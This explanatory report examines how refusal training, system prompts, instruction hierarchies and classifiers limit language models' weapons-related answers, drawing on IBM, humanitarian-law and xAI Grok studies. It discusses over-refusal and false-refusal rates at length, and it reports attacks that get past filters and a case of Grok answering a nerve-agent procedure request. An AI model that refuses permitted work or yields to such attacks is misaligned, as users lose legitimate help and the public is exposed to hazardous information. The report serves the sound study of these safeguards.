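# How Well Refusal Training and System Prompts Keep Language Models from Giving Out Weapons-Related Technical Information

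## What developers try to block, and how

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what is likely to come next. Developers first train these models on enormous collections of books, web pages and code, which include a good deal of chemistry, microbiology, nuclear physics and military engineering. A chatbot built on such a model can draw on all of this material, and developers try to keep it from giving out the parts that would help someone make or use a weapon.

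Developers rely mainly on two methods. Refusal training, which comes after the model has learned from general text, teaches it to decline certain requests. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Both methods change what a model is likely to write without removing anything it has learned.

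### Hazardous technical information

Hazardous technical information is knowledge that would materially help someone make, obtain or use a weapon, even if it also has lawful uses. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN, or CBRNE with explosives added) get most of the attention because they could kill so many people, but developers' rules also cover conventional weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit developing, procuring or using any weapon. Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* covers CBRN weapons, explosives, targeting and fire-control software, mounting weapons on drones and other vehicles, and attempts to evade export controls.

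Those rules bind customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking them. For the conduct of the model itself OpenAI publishes a separate document. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model must not provide any steps toward creating, obtaining or deploying a CBRN weapon, and a historical or educational purpose makes no difference. For information with both harmful and legitimate uses the line falls at the level of detail: the model should give neutral facts but no step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that would raise the risk. Asked whether the US government regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen, it should simply answer yes. Asked how to grow a harmful quantity of an agent from a tiny sample, it should refuse outright. (The document has changed since: OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August revision, mostly about teenagers, false premises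 and the model's limits, with no mention of weapons.)

Much of this knowledge is hard to block because it is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme would both have to grow viruses and keep them alive. Navigation code for a survey drone has a lot in common with that for an armed one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how researchers turned a tool built to lower the toxicity of molecules into one that raised it. It also cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. That skill is useful in a hospital laboratory, but it could also help someone trying to make a weapon.

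So developers have to ban particular purposes or degrees of detail, since they can hardly ban a whole subject. The model has very little to judge purpose by. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current conversation and rarely has the user's full situation or intent. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore make arrangements with some legitimate specialists outside the conversation. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case, and Anthropic has programmes that let people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

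Researchers still disagree about how much a chatbot's answers would help someone trying to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed: one study found substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks, earlier ones found little or none, and some experts think equipment, materials and laboratory skill remain the bigger obstacles. Several developers nonetheless released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices.

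### Refusal training

Refusal training starts from a model that has only learned to continue text. The model has no policy on what to refuse, so if it is given the start of a chemistry protocol, it will write more text in the same style, whatever the protocol produces.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer assembles pairs of requests and model answers, most of them ordinary (a question about cooking with a good reply), plus a smaller number that pair a harmful request with a refusal. The training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the example answers more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on reducing unnecessary refusals, writes the quantity to be minimised in the standard form:

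$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the example answer, $y_t$ the fragment at position $t$ of that answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that fragment given everything before it. The formula has no term for danger, so the model learns to imitate refusals the same way it learns to imitate any other answer. Even so, the method needs few refusal examples and is effective against crude requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

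A model trained to imitate examples of refusals may learn the wrong feature of them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the refusals in training data into the stock phrase that declines and the reason that follows it. The stock phrases led models to refuse harmless requests by encouraging them to react to superficial cues. Training on the reasons alone reduced the problem with little loss of safety. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives examples of superficial cues from database programming, where "inject", "drop" and "execute" are everyday words that look alarming in a safety data set.

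The third step is usually reinforcement learning. The model now writes its own answers, and people or another model given the policy score them. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scoring has to reward both refusing what the policy forbids and answering what it allows, since a model rewarded only for refusing could get the highest score by refusing everything.

The scoring also settles what the model does when it cannot tell which kind of request it has. Suppose that answering a forbidden request costs $V$ points and refusing an allowed one costs $F$, and that a given request has probability $p$ of being forbidden. Answering then costs $pV$ on average and refusing costs $(1-p)F$, so refusal is the better bet whenever

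$$p > \frac{F}{F+V}$$

If developers penalize a forbidden answer nine times as heavily as a needless refusal, training pushes the model to refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being forbidden. On a dual-use subject, that includes many honest questions. Developers can soften the choice by rewarding safe completions, which are answers that help as far as policy allows and leave out the hazardous part.

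Refusal training and system prompts leave the knowledge in the model. The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Bengio and colleagues report that users can undo the safety training of such models with further training. If refusal training had erased the underlying chemistry or biology, reversing it would mean teaching the model those subjects again. Researchers are working on a separate technique, called unlearning, to remove knowledge from models, but Bengio and colleagues describe it as hard to do robustly.

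Changing the training method does not solve this problem. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models of eight or nine billion parameters to refuse in three ways: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each decision, and preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse answers. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three. The models are small by current standards, so the result is weaker evidence about the largest commercial systems. But OpenAI writes that its own production models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended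 reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Such failures are to be expected with specialist weapons questions, which are rare in ordinary use and phrased in technical vocabulary.

### System prompts

A system prompt is text that the model reads before the user's first message, and using one requires no further training. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message, and any later replies and messages as one sequence, with special markers showing where each part begins and who supplied it. It predicts its reply from the whole sequence. An instruction such as "do not help with weapons" works, when it works, by making a refusal the more probable continuation.

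A system prompt and a user's request are both text, and the model's reply depends on both. The system prompt's instructions are not enforced by separate code in the way a password check is, which returns the same result however politely someone asks.

Several parties may write these instructions. In OpenAI's scheme, "system" messages come from OpenAI itself, while "developer" messages come from what OpenAI calls developers, the outside businesses that build products on its models, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot. Both kinds of message are system prompts in the general sense, and end users may not be aware of either.

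The main advantage of a system prompt is speed, since a company can rewrite a paragraph of it in an afternoon without changing the model. After tests showed that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, Anthropic largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt of its claude.ai chatbot. A business that uses the same models outside claude.ai, with its own system prompt, does not automatically get the fix.

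A model receives everything as text, so it also needs a way to decide which text takes priority. Developers usually use an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. Wallace and colleagues set out this approach in 2024. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that the hierarchy matters only when instructions conflict; otherwise the model should follow them all. OpenAI's version puts the fixed "root" rules of the Model Spec first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and then defaults. Web pages and files that the model reads have no authority. The ban on CBRN instructions is a root rule, so in principle neither a business's system prompt nor a user's arguments can override it.

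In principle, the system prompt outranks the user's prompt, but developers have to train the model to follow that ranking. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Another model rewrote half of the user prompts in the training set to conflict with the system prompt and left the other half compatible. The model being trained was rewarded for working out whether the prompts conflicted. If they did, it was supposed to obey the system prompt, reject the conflicting part of the request and still help with the rest. The compatible prompts matter because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to treat every user as an opponent.

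Each added level creates more possible conflicts for training to cover. With $k$ levels, there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs that can disagree. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from platform rules down to tool outputs, which produce ten pairs. Current models learn fewer than five levels, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), and it is unclear whether they can generalise to many more. Models learn the hierarchy through training, much as they learn refusal, and they don't always follow it even at the levels they were trained on. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much internal weight to the user's request and too little to the instruction above it.

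### Measuring refusal

Tests of these methods often use three measures. The violation rate, which some developers call the answer rate, is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to bypass a safeguard that produce a forbidden answer. A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a request that the developer's policy allows, and the false refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that the model refuses.

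Violation rates and attack success rates are easy to confuse, but they can differ a great deal for the same model. A violation rate usually comes from plain requests, while an attack success rate comes from people or programs trying hard to get past the model's refusals. In adversarial cybersecurity tests, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every request that wasn't refused counts as a successful attack, the attack success rates are 8.5% and 41%. These rates don't predict how often the models would answer an ordinary person who asked only once.

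False refusals belong beside the other two because caution alone can improve a violation rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated caution from judgement with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt, some urging the model to answer, some to refuse, some to ask for clarification. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests refused, which is one minus the violation rate, and $FA$ the share of safe requests refused. Then

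$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model tells the two kinds of request apart better. A lower $c$ means only that it refuses more readily.

System prompts mostly changed $c$, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that urged answering and 0.302 under prompts that urged refusal. The shift went the same way in all 13 models. System prompts had a much smaller effect on $d'$, which varied from model to model, while the choice of model had a very large one. Urging refusal therefore made models more willing to refuse without reliably making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For a model with $d'$ fixed at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, moving $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302 raises correct refusals from about 74% to about 82%, and false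 refusals from about 4% to nearly 7%. The exact sizes deserve some caution because the requests covered harm in general and the three leading commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 each. The direction makes sense, though, because telling a model to be careful gives it no new way to recognise a dangerous question.

All of these rates describe single requests or attempts, and a determined person can make many. Suppose that each try has a 2% chance of producing a forbidden answer and that the tries are independent. The chance that all 50 of 50 tries fail is $0.98^{50}$, so the chance of at least one success is

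$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. Ten tries give 18%, and 114 give 90%. For this reason some tests count success over a fixed number of tries. Bengio and colleagues show developers' figures of this kind for attacks in which hidden instructions in outside material hijack a model. The figures give the share that succeed within 10 attempts, a share that has fallen over time but remains fairly high.

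The 64% figure assumes that attempts are independent, which can make it too high or too low. An average of 2% might mean that the model always answers 2% of forbidden questions and never answers the rest, so 50 tries at one question would do no better than one. Even in less extreme cases, repeated tries at the same question tend to fail together. A developer that watches for repeated attempts may also close the account long before the fiftieth. But people learn from failure, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. The 64% is better read as a warning that small percentages can add up than as a forecast for any particular chatbot.

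Refusal training and system prompts both fail in some cases, so developers also use classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests, answers or a model's internal signals and block what they classify as hazardous. Classifiers also make mistakes, some of which developers accept deliberately. Anthropic set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5.1 model to keep blocking some harmless cybersecurity requests to get a wider safety margin.

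## Experiments comparing system prompts with fine-tuning

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research paper for the AAAI conference, contains one of the clearest comparisons of system prompts with further training, although it isn't about weapons. It describes attempts to confine models to a few permitted tasks. A business might want this for a shopping assistant, since some give coding advice that has nothing to do with their job. The confined model should answer requests within its tasks, refuse all others, and do its permitted work as well as before.

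### Five ways to confine a model

The simplest method was a two-sentence system prompt. It told the model to answer only requests for allowed tasks, such as sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is favourable), and to reply to all others with "I cannot answer that." The researchers kept this prompt in place when they tested the other methods, so the results for those methods show what training adds to a prompt.

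The supervised fine-tuning data paired permitted requests with correct answers and all other requests with the fixed refusal sentence. Preference learning used the same material in comparisons that ranked the real answer above the refusal for permitted requests and below it for all others.

A probe is a classifier that works without changing the language model. In this case, it is a small network that uses the model's internal signals to allow or block an answer.

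Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 to stop dangerous output, train the internal signals directly. Let $r(q)$ be the model's original signals for a request $q$ and $r'(q)$ its signals after training. For a permitted request $a$ and an unwanted request $b$, training minimises

$$\alpha\,\lVert r'(a)-r(a)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\max\{0,\ \cos(r'(b),r(b))\}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that change as training proceeds. The first term keeps the signals for permitted requests close to where they were. The second pushes the signals for unwanted requests until they stand at right angles to the originals, at which point the model can no longer write a sensible answer. The results look odd. When the researchers asked for a letter to one's younger self, the model with only a system prompt ignored its instructions and wrote the letter. The model with circuit breakers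 produced a few words and then "TV" over and over.

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers.

The experiments used three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, Mistral 7B, Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The requests came mostly from a public collection of language tasks, such as summarising news, completing transcripts, writing story endings and working out what a described function would return. Training normally used 2,048 permitted and 2,048 unwanted requests.

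Each test measured the quality of answers to permitted requests and three refusal rates: for permitted requests, for unwanted requests of a kind that appeared in training, and for unwanted requests of a kind that did not. In a longer version of the paper, posted earlier, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) explain how they counted refusals. A program searched the first 30 characters of each reply for words such as "cannot", "unable" and "sorry". For circuit breakers, it also counted repetitive gibberish as a refusal. The gibberish detector disagreed with human judgement on one of 90 sample replies. The method is crude, but it suits models that have learned one stock refusal.

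### Requests unlike those in training

The most complete results are for Mistral 7B in two experiments. In one, the model was allowed to do six kinds of language task and had to refuse mathematics and program execution. In the other, it had to refuse the language tasks and was allowed to do the other two. Neither experiment trained the model on question answering or on general requests, such as one for a lunch recipe. The table shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

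| Method | Language tasks permitted: permitted / seen / unseen | Maths and programs permitted: permitted / seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 / 70 / 42 | 16 / 33 / 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 / 95 / 28 | 0 / 99 / 52 |
| Preference learning | 1 / 100 / 54 | 1 / 100 / 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 / 100 / 79 | 16 / 100 / 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 / 100 / 54 | 26 / 100 / 64 |
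| Probe | 19 / 100 / 91 | 4 / 100 / 93 |

Every form of training produced refusal rates of at least 95% on the kinds of request it covered. The system prompt alone produced rates of 70% and 33%, and it also led to refusals of some permitted requests.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse on unseen kinds of request. In the first experiment, the fine-tuned model refused 95% of the unwanted requests it had trained on but only 28% of the rest, below the 42% that the system prompt achieved without training. The model had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programs but become less likely to follow the instruction to refuse everything else. Circuit breakers and probes generalised best, with refusal rates of 79% to 96% on unseen kinds of unwanted request. But the probe also refused 19% of permitted requests in the first experiment, a serious drawback for a business whose customers mostly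 ask permitted questions.

These figures come from one small model. Each "unseen" figure averages only two kinds of request, and the results varied widely in some cases. Some general requests may also have overlapped with permitted work such as story writing, so a perfect score may not have been possible in the first experiment.

Fine-tuning did better in the second experiment, where the model refused 52% of unseen requests. That experiment also trained the model on six kinds of unwanted request, compared with two in the first. The permitted tasks differed too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of variety, but Yunis and colleagues tested that separately. They permitted only sentiment analysis and trained on a growing number of kinds of unwanted request, keeping the total at 2,048 examples. Supervised fine-tuning generalised poorly from a narrow set and much better from a varied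 one, while circuit breakers had their advantage when variety was low. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128.

The researchers still recommend fine-tuning or a probe as the default, because varied examples are usually easy to collect and circuit breakers are hard to tune. Small changes in training length could greatly change how well circuit breakers performed.

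Yunis and colleagues also tried finer distinctions, such as permitting summaries of news and refusing all other summaries. Most methods could learn this when the training data included the other summaries as examples to refuse. Without those examples, supervised fine-tuning and preference learning did poorly on closely related requests, while circuit breakers and probes still did well. The team then simulated users trying to get round the restriction. System prompts and supervised fine-tuning did poorly against these users, circuit breakers and probes did better, and no method came close to perfect.

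### A safety prompt about the laws of war

*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested a system prompt on a subject much closer to weapons, international humanitarian law. This law governs conduct in war. It protects civilians, prisoners and medical workers, and bans certain weapons and methods. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists 161 customary rules. The researchers wrote 322 requests that openly broke these rules, including one for the weapons that do the most damage regardless of harm to civilians, and gave the requests to eight commercial and open-weight models.

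Three language models then voted on whether each reply was a refusal and whether it gave an explanation. The researchers checked some of the votes by hand. They repeated the test with a standard system prompt that listed what humanitarian and human rights law forbids and requires, and that told the model to mention, where relevant, that an action was illegal. The last two columns below give explained refusals as a percentage of all 322 requests.

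| Model | Refused, no safety prompt (%) | Explained refusals, no safety prompt (%) | Explained refusals, safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.1 | 7.8 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 24.5 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8 | 36.0 | 91.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2 | 35.4 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0 | 56.2 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Large | 88.8 | 70.5 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5 | 74.1 | 86.0 |
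| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8 | 80.1 | 91.9 |

Explanations became more common in all eight models, and sharply so in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The increase is not very surprising, since the prompt asked for roughly what the judges were counting. The result shows that a few paragraphs of text can change how a model refuses, but it is weaker evidence that they change whether it refuses.

Mavi and colleagues suggest that the prompt also led several models to refuse requests they had previously answered, but they give no refusal rates for the second round. Their table confirms an increase in refusals only for Mistral Large, which refused 286 of the 322 requests without the prompt and gave 300 explained refusals with it, an increase of at least 14. The other seven models gave fewer explained refusals in the second round than total refusals in the first, so the table doesn't show whether their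 refusals increased.

With the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more lawful questions, such as how troops can distinguish themselves from civilians. The share of harmless requests it answered rose from 65.5% to 94.4%. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's results, by contrast, prompts that urged refusal generally made models refuse more requests of every kind. The prompt given to Claude may have worked differently because it told the model what the law requires as well as what it forbids. Mavi and colleagues report the figure for only one model, so it may not hold for others.

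Technical wording and requests for code still caused failures. One request combined a drone-programming task with an attack on hospitals. The models objected, but some supplied part of the code anyway. The researchers give no failure rate for such requests, and they acknowledge that most of their 322 requests were short and blatant, unlike much real misuse. A program that checks for "sorry" at the start of a reply, as in the IBM experiments, would wrongly count an objection followed by code as a refusal.

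### How reliably models follow system prompts

The system prompt may have performed poorly in IBM's experiments partly because of the models' age and size. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, such as over formatting and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for some the instruction's source made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B, one of IBM's three models, usually followed the user.

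Newer and larger models follow system prompts more reliably. *IH-Benchmark*, from the security company HiddenLayer, tests 32 model configurations on 499 cases in which a user asks for something the system prompt rules out. On average, the models kept to the system prompt 84.6% of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3% and the open-weight Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%. When the system prompt confined a model to certain topics, which is close to what IBM attempted, average compliance was 97.1%. A company that wants a chatbot to discuss only its products can now usually achieve this with a system prompt alone.

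Compliance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a matched subset of cases, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. When the researchers added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, compliance rose to 93.2%. A third version also required a scripted refusal, and average compliance fell to 85.0%, though some of those failures may have come from models that followed the rule but skipped the script. Broad bans were harder to enforce than narrow ones. Models obeyed a ban on a single software tool in 89.5% of cases and a ban on all tools in 53.2%.

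A real system prompt usually contains several rules. Mu, Lu and colleagues (*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, 2025) collected prompts from public chatbot libraries and found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt that were specific enough to test. Eliav (*Prompt Design at Scale*, 2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules, it failed to obey them all in any of 160 attempts, and the other four models' success rates were at or near zero.

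Some of that collapse is arithmetic. If a model follows each of $N$ rules independently with probability $p$, it follows them all with probability $p^N$. Sonnet 5's score with 10 rules implies a $p$ of about 99.4%, and at that rate 80 rules should have given

$$0.938^{8} \approx 0.60$$

or 60% perfect essays. It produced none, so the model must have become less reliable on individual rules as they piled up. One misplaced word was enough to fail an essay, so the test can't show whether a ban on weapons information would be among the first rules to go. It does suggest that a safety rule is better off in a short prompt. The operator may not notice when a rule fails, either, because, as *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out, a model that drops an instruction raises no error.

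Models did not reliably follow rules better when the rules were in the system prompt. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt into the user's message, compliance improved in two models, fell in two and did not clearly change in Sonnet 5.

Developers can also use fine-tuning to make system prompts work better. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations built around about 1,850 realistic system prompts, first by imitation and then by preference learning. Imitation alone raised its score on handwritten tests of system-prompt compliance from 47.3% to 50.6%, and adding preference learning raised it to 66.9%, slightly above GPT-4o mini's 64.4%. On a second test, which used unrelated tasks as distractions, imitation alone cut the score from 61.9% to 29.2%, and adding preference learning raised it to 81.0%. As at IBM, training on good examples alone could make a model worse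 in situations the examples didn't cover.

### From harmless tasks to weapons information

Restricting a chatbot to one job also gives it some protection against weapons questions. A shopping assistant can refuse a question about nerve agents because it is off-topic, just as it would refuse one about poetry, without having to recognise any danger. A general assistant does have to recognise the danger, because the questions it must refuse fall within subjects it must otherwise discuss.

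IBM's test with news summaries is the closest parallel, because it also required the model to separate permitted requests from similar forbidden ones. It suggests that refusal training for weapons needs examples from both sides of the line in each specialist field the policy covers. Varied examples are not easy to find for weapons information, whereas Yunis and colleagues could assume they were for their task. Someone has to know the field well enough to write realistic hazardous questions and to say which answers would actually help.

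The percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to how often commercial models refuse weapons requests. Mistral 7B had presumably never learned to refuse mathematics before IBM's researchers asked it to, whereas commercial models already have considerable refusal training on weapons. That training may explain why all eight models in the humanitarian law study refused at least 88% of blatant requests without a safety prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* leaves open whether its findings about formatting conflicts extend to safety.

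The pattern in IBM's results seems more likely to carry over to weapons questions. A model can refuse nearly everything that resembles its training examples and still answer most of what does not. If refusal training on weapons works the same way, a high score on familiar questions about explosives would be weak evidence that the model would refuse an unusual question on missile guidance. None of these experiments tested whether it does work that way. Mistakes are also much less tolerable with weapons questions, whereas a shop loses little if its assistant writes an occasional poem. xAI moved its chatbot Grok from a written policy to a trained one, which offers a more direct test.

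## Grok and the move from a written policy to a trained one

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build Grok, is now part of SpaceX and trades as SpaceXAI. In August 2025 it was relying heavily on a refusal policy written into Grok's system prompt. By April 2026 it was describing refusals trained into the model. Its own documents record the change, and it kept some of the same tests throughout, which makes a rough comparison possible. Most of the test questions are private, so outsiders have to take the company's scores largely on trust.

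### A release without a safety report

In February 2025, xAI published a draft risk management framework for its models (xAI, 2025). The company said it intended to build adequate safeguards into Grok before general release, but left the choice of tests and thresholds for malicious use to a later version.

xAI had not published that version when it released Grok 4 in July. Nor did it publish a system card, also called a model card, which is the report in which developers usually describe a new model's safety tests. (A system card has nothing to do with a system prompt.) Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave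 no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered whether the tests would have shown a need for more safeguards.

xAI was already using system prompts for quick repairs. Soon after the release, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own on political subjects. The company changed the prompts and published the details. The problem had nothing to do with weapons, but the same kind of repair soon became a large part of xAI's weapons safeguards.

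### The policy in the system prompt

xAI published the missing documents on 20 August 2025. Its Risk Management Framework (2025) set out the rules, and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gave test results. The company acknowledged that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crimes. To address this, it introduced what it called a basic refusal policy, under which Grok should decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm. The policy covers harms including violent crime, fraud and hacking, with extra emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons.

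Grok 4 had some safety training, but xAI put the policy itself in the system prompt, along with a warning about attempts to get around it. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and xAI found that it worked through the policy in those steps. xAI reports that with the policy in place, Grok refused far more harmful requests and was more precise about which ones it refused. xAI did not publish refusal rates for Grok without the policy, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

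xAI deliberately limited refusals to requests with clear malicious intent, arguing that a model sees so little context that it often can't tell malicious intent from curiosity. In later model cards, the company adds that it wants to avoid refusing questions that are merely sensitive or controversial. OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, rules out CBRN instructions whatever the user's purpose.

A rule about intent doesn't cover someone who asks a technical question without giving a reason, because the question shows no intent. xAI covered part of this gap with input filters, which are classifiers that screen requests. Under the framework, xAI filters for narrow topics at critical steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, such as planning, evading supply controls and obtaining materials. It chose the steps with specialists from four organisations, including the biosecurity group SecureBio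 and the research institute RAND. When a filter detects one of these topics, the user gets a short message declining to answer, whether or not their intent is clear.

xAI had reason to want this second layer. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of practical virology on which human experts averaged about 22%. The company didn't test Grok 4's nuclear or radiological capabilities, and it described no filter for those subjects. xAI reasoned that governments restrict the relevant information, so the model had probably not trained on much of it, and that nuclear materials are hard to obtain. The system prompt was the additional protection there.

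Conventional weapons got less attention. The policy prohibits help with producing, modifying or distributing weapons or explosives, but xAI's model cards describe no filter for them. For a question about a guidance system, for example, the protection would have had to come mainly from the model's training and instructions.

### Fewer than 1 in 20

The August framework also set the threshold that the draft had left open. xAI and SecureBio put together a private set of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. xAI (2025) kept this threshold in December, when it rewrote the framework to comply with a new California law on advanced AI.

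One critic wrote that thresholds like xAI's are nearly meaningless, because meeting them is little evidence of safety. xAI had not said whether the limit applied when people were trying to defeat the safeguards. A fixed list of questions also can't show what persistent users would get the model to reveal. Anyone who finds one reliable way past the safeguards can keep using it, however well the model resists other attempts.

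An average can also hide complete failure on one topic. Suppose the restricted questions are spread evenly over 25 topics, and a model refuses every question on 24 of them but answers every question on the last. Its answer rate is 4%, so it passes. The threshold also doesn't limit false refusals, although the question set includes harmless questions that could be used to measure them.

The same critic reported that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for procedures to make a nerve agent about a week after xAI published its near-zero violation rates. It began refusing soon afterwards. This is one person's report about one request, but it is hard to reconcile with a working filter for chemical weapons. It is easier to reconcile with the refusal test results, because that test used questions with clear criminal intent, which a bare request for a procedure lacks.

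xAI's model cards from this period don't give an answer rate for the threshold's own question set. The nearest figures are in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, which reports how often a new input filter missed requests for restricted knowledge. It missed 3% in biology and almost none in chemistry. When the requests included an attack meant to defeat the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. Those rates are well above 1 in 20, but they don't show that Grok 4.1 failed the threshold, since a request that gets past the filter still reaches a model with its own refusal training.

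### From instructions to training

Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model from September 2025, combined the two methods. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI trained it on examples of correct refusals and placed a fixed safety prompt before every conversation, ahead of any system prompt the customer wrote. xAI also trained the model to follow a simple instruction hierarchy, in which it obeyed the customer's instructions only where they did not violate the safety policy.

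xAI trained Grok 4.1 on suitable answers to both harmless and harmful requests. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company first fine-tuned Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, a method similar to one of OpenAI's, and then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests to help it better distinguish between them. Some of the training used attacks that the model helped produce.

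In that April card, xAI no longer lists a safety system prompt among the measures against misuse, though its frameworks continued to include system prompts. xAI had instead trained Grok 4.20 to apply the policy that Grok 4 was given at the start of a conversation.

The table gives the violation rates from six cards, as percentages. Where xAI tested several versions of a model, the figures are for the API version of Grok 4, the reasoning versions of Grok 4 Fast and 4.1, and the single-agent version of Grok 4.20. Where the third column has two figures separated by a slash, the first is for attacks in the user's message and the second is for attacks in the system prompt.

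| Model and date of card | Plain requests | With an attack added | Harmful agent tasks | Languages of plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 14 | English only, by mistake |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 8 | English only, by mistake |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 7 | 2 / 2 | 14 | Six |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 30 | Six |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 1.1 | 0.73 combined | Not reported | Six |
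| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93 | 0.04 | Not reported | Six |

For the first four models, the plain requests came from an internal set of several thousand that break xAI's policy. Each is a single message, and another model judges whether Grok refused. The set covers many kinds of crime, so weapons account for only part of each score. It exists in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, but in November xAI discovered that it had run only the English requests for its earlier model cards. The company warned readers not to compare the new figures with the old ones, so the rise from 0% to 7% doesn't show that Grok 4.1 was less safe than Grok 4.

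The fairest comparison is between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which were tested on the same set of requests in all six languages. The violation rate fell from 7% to 0%. This is good evidence that Grok 4.20 was better at refusing openly harmful requests. The new training is the most likely reason, although xAI made many other changes to the model at the same time. The 0% is also rounded, so a model could answer 14 requests in a set of 3,000 and still score 0.00.

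Oddly, Grok 4.1 answered a smaller share of requests when xAI added an attack. The company may have been looking for requests that the model would otherwise have refused, which would leave out those it already answered. Another possibility is that a familiar attack makes a request look more suspicious.

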